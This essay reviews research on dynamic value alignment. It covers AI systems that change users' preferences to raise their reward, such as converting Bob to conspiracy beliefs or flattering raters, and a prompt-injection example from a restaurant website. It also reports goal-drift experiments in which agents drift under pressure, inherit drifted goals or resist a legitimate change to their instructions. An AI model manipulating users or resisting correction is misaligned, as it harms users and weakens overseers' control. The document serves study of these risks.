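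Inferring people's values cannot settle whose priorities should prevail. Hunt and colleagues argue that when the values behind a goal conflict, the teammates must negotiate or a higher authority must step in. The system could make the negotiation easier by showing the soldiers which buildings they disagree about. Their commander could then set a single threshold, say 30%, before the search begins. The estimated weights would start a discussion but would not change the system's advice until someone with authority had approved the threshold.

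In Bhat and colleagues' study, each student worked alone with the adviser, so the results don't show what happens to trust when adapting to one person means moving away from another. A soldier who sees the advice shift towards her teammate's preferences may trust it less, even if the team's average trust goes up.

### Copying a person or complementing her

A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. Suppose the traveller picks the wrong flight one time in ten when she is tired. An adviser that had learned to reproduce her tired choices would approve all of these mistakes, while an independent adviser that was wrong equally often, but on unrelated occasions, would disagree with nine in ten of them and give her a reason to check her choice.

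An adviser that adopts someone's value weights can still offer some kinds of second opinion. Bhat and colleagues' adviser had information about the threat at each site that the student lacked, so it could share her priorities and still correct her on the facts. But it could no longer question how she weighed those priorities against each other. If she began rushing because she was bored, it would infer that she cared more about time and recommend that she rush.

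Studies of driving style show that copying what people do can also fail to give them what they want. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator, then brought them back as passengers. Each student unknowingly experienced their own driving style, as well as an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. Some complained that their own driving left other cars too much room.

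A car that used IRL on these students' driving could therefore learn how they drive without learning how they want to be driven. Letting them request a car that "drives like me" would not have been much better, since many didn't know how they drove. Their preferences also changed with the task. The group was small and chose among only four styles, so the experiment couldn't show which style each person would have liked best. But *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* also found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful automated vehicles more than aggressive ones.

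Cars can still drive differently for different people. Schrum and colleagues start from a person's own driving style and adjust it. Their system describes the style with three numbers and finds the direction these numbers move as driving becomes more aggressive. It can then make the car more cautious than the driver while keeping the driver's other habits, such as how much time they spend in the left lane. Schrum and colleagues trained the system on 30 people and tested it on 24 more, and found that how much people preferred a car with a style like their own depended partly on personality.

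People can also trust a car more when it keeps adapting to changes in their preferences, a finding Bhat and colleagues report from *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022). This is closer to dynamic value alignment than the reconnaissance mission was, because the preferences themselves could change. *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared different signals for a car to adapt to. Its 36 participants liked a car that adapted to their trust after each road event better than one that adapted to their preferred driving style or one that didn't adapt. They also took over the controls less often with that car. Fewer takeovers are good if the car is driving well, but they could also mean that people have stopped intervening when they should.

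Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, make a broader case against copying. They want designers to judge an AI by what it and a person achieve together over a whole series of interactions. They call a partnership complementary when

result(person and AI) > max(result(person alone), result(AI alone))

By this definition, higher trust isn't enough. Bhat and colleagues' experiments had no missions without an adviser, so they can't show whether any version helped the students do better than they would have alone. Help can also meet the definition even if people don't enjoy it. A programmer may prefer an assistant that writes code immediately to one that first indicates it is unsure, but the second may leave her with fewer errors to find later. Chen and colleagues add that human teams tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only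 one member knows. An AI that reproduces a member's views would worsen this problem.

Their paper sets out a research agenda drawn from a workshop with 70 participants. The hardest part of that agenda is deciding when the AI should resist the user. For example, a booking system could rank flights for a business trip using the $80 an hour at which the traveller values her time, and still tell her that flight A is cancelled less often than she thinks. If she then chose A for an urgent meeting, against her usual pattern, the system could ask whether she had noticed the arrival time before concluding that her priorities had changed.

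## Which changes a system should follow

Even if a system could detect every change in a person's priorities immediately and accurately, its designers would still have to decide which changes it should follow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. The change is easy to detect because Alice stated both preferences clearly. But the assistant must either help with an order she had asked it to refuse or overrule an adult's decision about what she eats.

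Alice's first request was about her later requests, so making one of those can't be enough to cancel it. Tests for stale intent would still count the refusal as an error, because they treat her later request as withdrawing the first.

In a second version of the story, the assistant's developers train it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad habits. She ends up content and approves of everything the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

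### A model in which the person changes too

The usual mathematical model of a system acting over time has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model adds the person's evaluative state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each step follows the probabilities

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. The action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps taken when the person is in a different state. Alice on her diet can judge the burger she will want next month.

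The traveller's two kinds of trip are not normatively ambiguous, but Bob's case is, because no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every R_θ he could come to have. A system can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer he always wants it, even if he were to stop believing. The first showing costs 100 points, because natural Bob scores it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, the total is

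−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

Leaving him alone earns at most 10 points a step, or 30 over three steps, while influencing him earns 100 over the same three steps. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever H exceeds 2.

If natural Bob thinks conversion is so bad, he could score it low enough to outweigh everything that follows. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever. Adding up the points also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is hard to establish.

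The same incentive can arise when booking flights. Suppose a system tries to minimise the total cost of a trip, including the traveller's time at the hourly value she gives it. When she travels on business, she values her time at $80 an hour, and the best option is flight B, at $660. If the system could persuade her that her time is worth only $15 an hour, flight A would cost her $315. The system would record an improvement of $345, but she would be $240 worse off at her original $80 an hour.

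### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of a person's selves evaluates the outcome. The table shows what a system would do under each one in three examples. In the first, Bob starts in his natural state. In the second, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. In the third, a news site's reader enjoys clickbait at first but then loses faith in the site.

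| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, judged at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The total, judged by the person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Shows news |
| Initial reward | The total, judged by the person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
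| Natural shifts reward | The total, judged by the selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how his preferences would have developed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait |
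| Privileged reward | The total, judged by one self that the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Gains that leave no self worse off than if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Maximising real-time reward is similar to what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks. Final reward gives a system even more freedom to manipulate, because the person's earlier judgements don't count. Converting Bob would increase the system's reward even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to maximising final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

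Optimizing for initial reward, which judges outcomes by the user's starting values, seems safer because the system can't improve its score by changing those values. But if Bob were already a believer at the start, the system would keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. Retraining it from time to time might not help, because Bob would keep asking for the same material. In Derek's case, the system pushes him into poetry to satisfy an ambition, but he loses that ambition when he becomes a poet and then dislikes every step of the life the system chose for him.

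Natural shifts reward would let Bob change his mind in his own time, but a system using it couldn't help anyone improve more than they would have alone. It also wouldn't help Derek, whose ambition would have lasted if the system had done nothing. Myopic reward protects Bob because converting him increases reward only from the third step. It doesn't protect the reader, since clickbait increases reward immediately and does its harm later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Privileged reward can give a good result if the designer picks the right self, which was the original problem.

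Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) avoid unwanted influence in all three examples, but they do so by doing nothing, if ordinary news counts as the site's default. ParetoUD first rules out any policy that even one reachable self would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

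### Testing the choice between manipulation and inaction

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples support this, but they chose the examples and payoffs and judged which behaviour was acceptable themselves. A single example can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but it can't show how often a real assistant would face such a case.

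ParetoUD also permits more than the table suggests. Suppose the traveller would book flight B for $420 without any help, and might value her time at $15 or $80 an hour. The system can't move her to flight A, because she would lose $240 if she values her time at $80 an hour. But it can find her the same seat for $400, because she gains $20 at either value. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. That is a fair criticism where a person's selves disagree, but much of what people want from an assistant is help that all their selves would accept, such as finding a cheaper seat.

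Unanimous approval also doesn't guarantee that the system's methods are acceptable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, the system makes him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. None of his possible selves rates this as worse than the system doing nothing, but Carroll and colleagues can't say whether it is acceptable.

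Their best argument compares Bob's case with Diana's, and it doesn't depend on how often such cases arise. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for the times she is tired. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, so anyone who would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone can't be following a rule based only on those numbers.

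Carroll and colleagues accept that this argument relies partly on what the model leaves out. For example, Diana may have hired the trainer for this purpose, and Bob may have come to believe things that are false. If the model included such facts, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts for a system that deals with every part of a person's life. That seems right, but a designer with a narrower task may need only a few of them.

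They are also less pessimistic than their results might suggest. They point out that people generally manage to help one another in ways they find acceptable, without any theory of what is best for someone who changes. AI assistants might be able to do the same. This is encouraging, but a friend who helps Alice probably knows her history and has to face her afterwards, whereas a company can test thousands of messages on its customers and keep whichever sell the most fast food.

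Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that systems should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of following a person's preferences alone. They think a single reward function is often good enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh competing considerations. It is harder to use one for assistants that serve someone over years and across many parts of life.

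### Momentary wants and lasting values

The simplest rule would be to follow whatever the person wants now. The online essay *static vs dynamic alignment* favors this over following what the person wanted when the developers trained the system. It is a sensible default for most flight bookings, but harder to defend for Alice, because what she wants now may change by morning.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research showing that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so a preference can reverse merely because the moment of choice has arrived. Suppose a burger gives Alice 6 points of pleasure tonight and costs her 10 points of health later, and she counts anything in the future at half its value (the numbers are invented):

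a week before: 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2

tonight: 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1

A diner turns down a burger a week ahead but orders it on the night, although the weights she gives to pleasure and health stay the same. A system that considered only that night's request would wrongly infer that her values had changed.

The assistant could check by asking about a choice that isn't immediate, such as what she would like for dinner next week. If she still chooses fast food, her priorities have probably changed, but if she chooses a salad, tonight's request looks more like a lapse. The wording of the question also matters. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Asking "Do you want to give up on your health?" would likewise get a different answer from asking what she wants to eat.

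*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on unstable moral judgements in the feedback used to train AI, also argues that the reason for a change matters, and that a judgement should not get more weight merely because it is the latest. A later judgement may deserve more weight if the person has had time to form a settled view, and less if she has stopped considering all the information in front of her.

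Kanwal and Tran turn reflection into a formal limit on what a system may do:

D(τ, θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's evaluative state at the end, D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This constraint would rule out many decisions that people regret. But like final reward, it relies on the final self's judgment, and Bob the believer has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and safeguards for people's beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come from those. They present their framework as a sketch and haven't tested it.

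Reflection can also fail when someone has adapted to bad conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that preferences may adjust to an oppressive or addictive environment without becoming better informed. A traveller whose employer has refused for years to pay for flight B may sincerely say that nine-hour journeys don't bother her. An assistant could reasonably keep booking flight A while the employer's rule lasts, then show her both flights again when it ends.

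### Promises meant to bind

Alice's first request resembles that of Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he could hear the Sirens. He expected to change his mind and gave instructions for when he did. The traveller who asks for the cheapest flight to Boston is only saying what she wants at the time, so a later message can replace her request.

An assistant therefore has to record whether an instruction was meant to survive a change of mind. It should ask when the person gives the instruction, because if it asks Alice during a craving, her answer will reflect the craving. It could also ask how she wants to be able to cancel the instruction. She might choose a one-day delay, so that the assistant refuses her request for a burger tonight but follows her new wishes tomorrow if she still wants to cancel.

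Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on q, the probability that her request is a lapse. Using the same invented numbers, ordering the burger during a lapse costs her 4 points, the 10 points of lost health minus the 6 of pleasure, with neither discounted. If she has really stopped caring about the health cost, refusing costs her the 6 points of pleasure. Waiting is better when

4 × q > 6 × (1 − q)

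or when q is above 0.6. Alice predicted such lapses herself, which is a reason to start with a high estimate of q. However, the calculation counts her health at full value even though tonight she counts it at half. That favours the judgement of her calmer self, and it is more defensible because she asked for it in advance.

A promise with no way out would create the same lock-in as the initial reward objective. People's circumstances change, and Alice's doctor may tell her the diet is no longer necessary. The assistant's power also matters. Its refusal is only an inconvenience she once asked for if she can walk to a restaurant, but it is much harder to justify if the assistant controls her money or is her only way to get food.

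### Changes the system caused

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system influences someone if its actions make her evaluative state develop differently from how it probably would have if the system had done nothing. This comparison is hard to make for one person, because nobody can observe how she would have developed without the system, but it is easier for a group. For example, a booking site that lists fast flights first could switch that ordering off for a random sample of customers. If those customers later paid an average of $15 to save an hour and everyone else paid $25, the ordering would have raised the average by about $10.

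Experiments on this scale are feasible. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw and shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, before the 2018 US election, researchers randomly chose people to give up Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

A system can be right to follow a change that it caused. People use tutors and therapists because they want to change, and an assistant may change the traveller's choice by telling her something useful, such as that flight A is often late. Influence is more suspect when it works through fear or concealment, or when the system's owner profits from it. If the booking site earns more from expensive tickets, it shouldn't treat the extra $10 as evidence of what its customers value. It could estimate their weights from the sample that never saw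 the special ordering, or ask them directly.

Some influence is unavoidable, because even a neutral list has to put one flight at the top. Kanwal and Tran's model therefore separates what a system does from how it presents options and asks questions. Designers and institutions are responsible for the presentation and can change it without retraining the system.

### Goals that move by mistake

The last criterion is whether the person asking has the authority to make the change. In an army, the chain of command settles this, but an assistant that reads emails and web pages has to judge the authority behind each message. Alice's assistant should follow her request to change her diet, but not text on a restaurant's website instructing it to ignore her earlier restrictions. If an agent whose goals can change has no way to tell the two apart, anyone who can put text in front of it may be able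 to change its goals.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the preceding text grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue its patterns, and this tendency correlated with drift.

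Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. In their main simulation, an agent manages a fund and has to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to protect the environment. They measure drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested the whole budget, this is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at or near zero.

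Many of the models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, then let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a related test with a longer history, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

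An agent can also be too resistant to change. In another test, Menon and colleagues had the agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The change came from the source entitled to make it, though no new message announced it. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although both had resisted pressure from stakeholders almost perfectly. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

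The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have scored highly on a test of resistance alone, despite failing to accept a real change. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that are harder to push off course may also be harder to correct. GPT-5.1 did well at both resisting pressure and accepting a real change, so the two abilities are compatible, at least in a simple simulation with two opposed goals. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading experiment only ten times, and developers have since released newer models.

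These tests also treat the original instructions as the only legitimate source of the goal. In a second simulation, an agent orders the queue in an emergency room and is instructed to put insured patients first. Patients in critical condition have a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages from the hospital's administration urge the agent to go by medical need. The test counts an agent that does so as having drifted. In a real hospital, the administration might well have the authority to make that change, and many people would want the agent to follow it.
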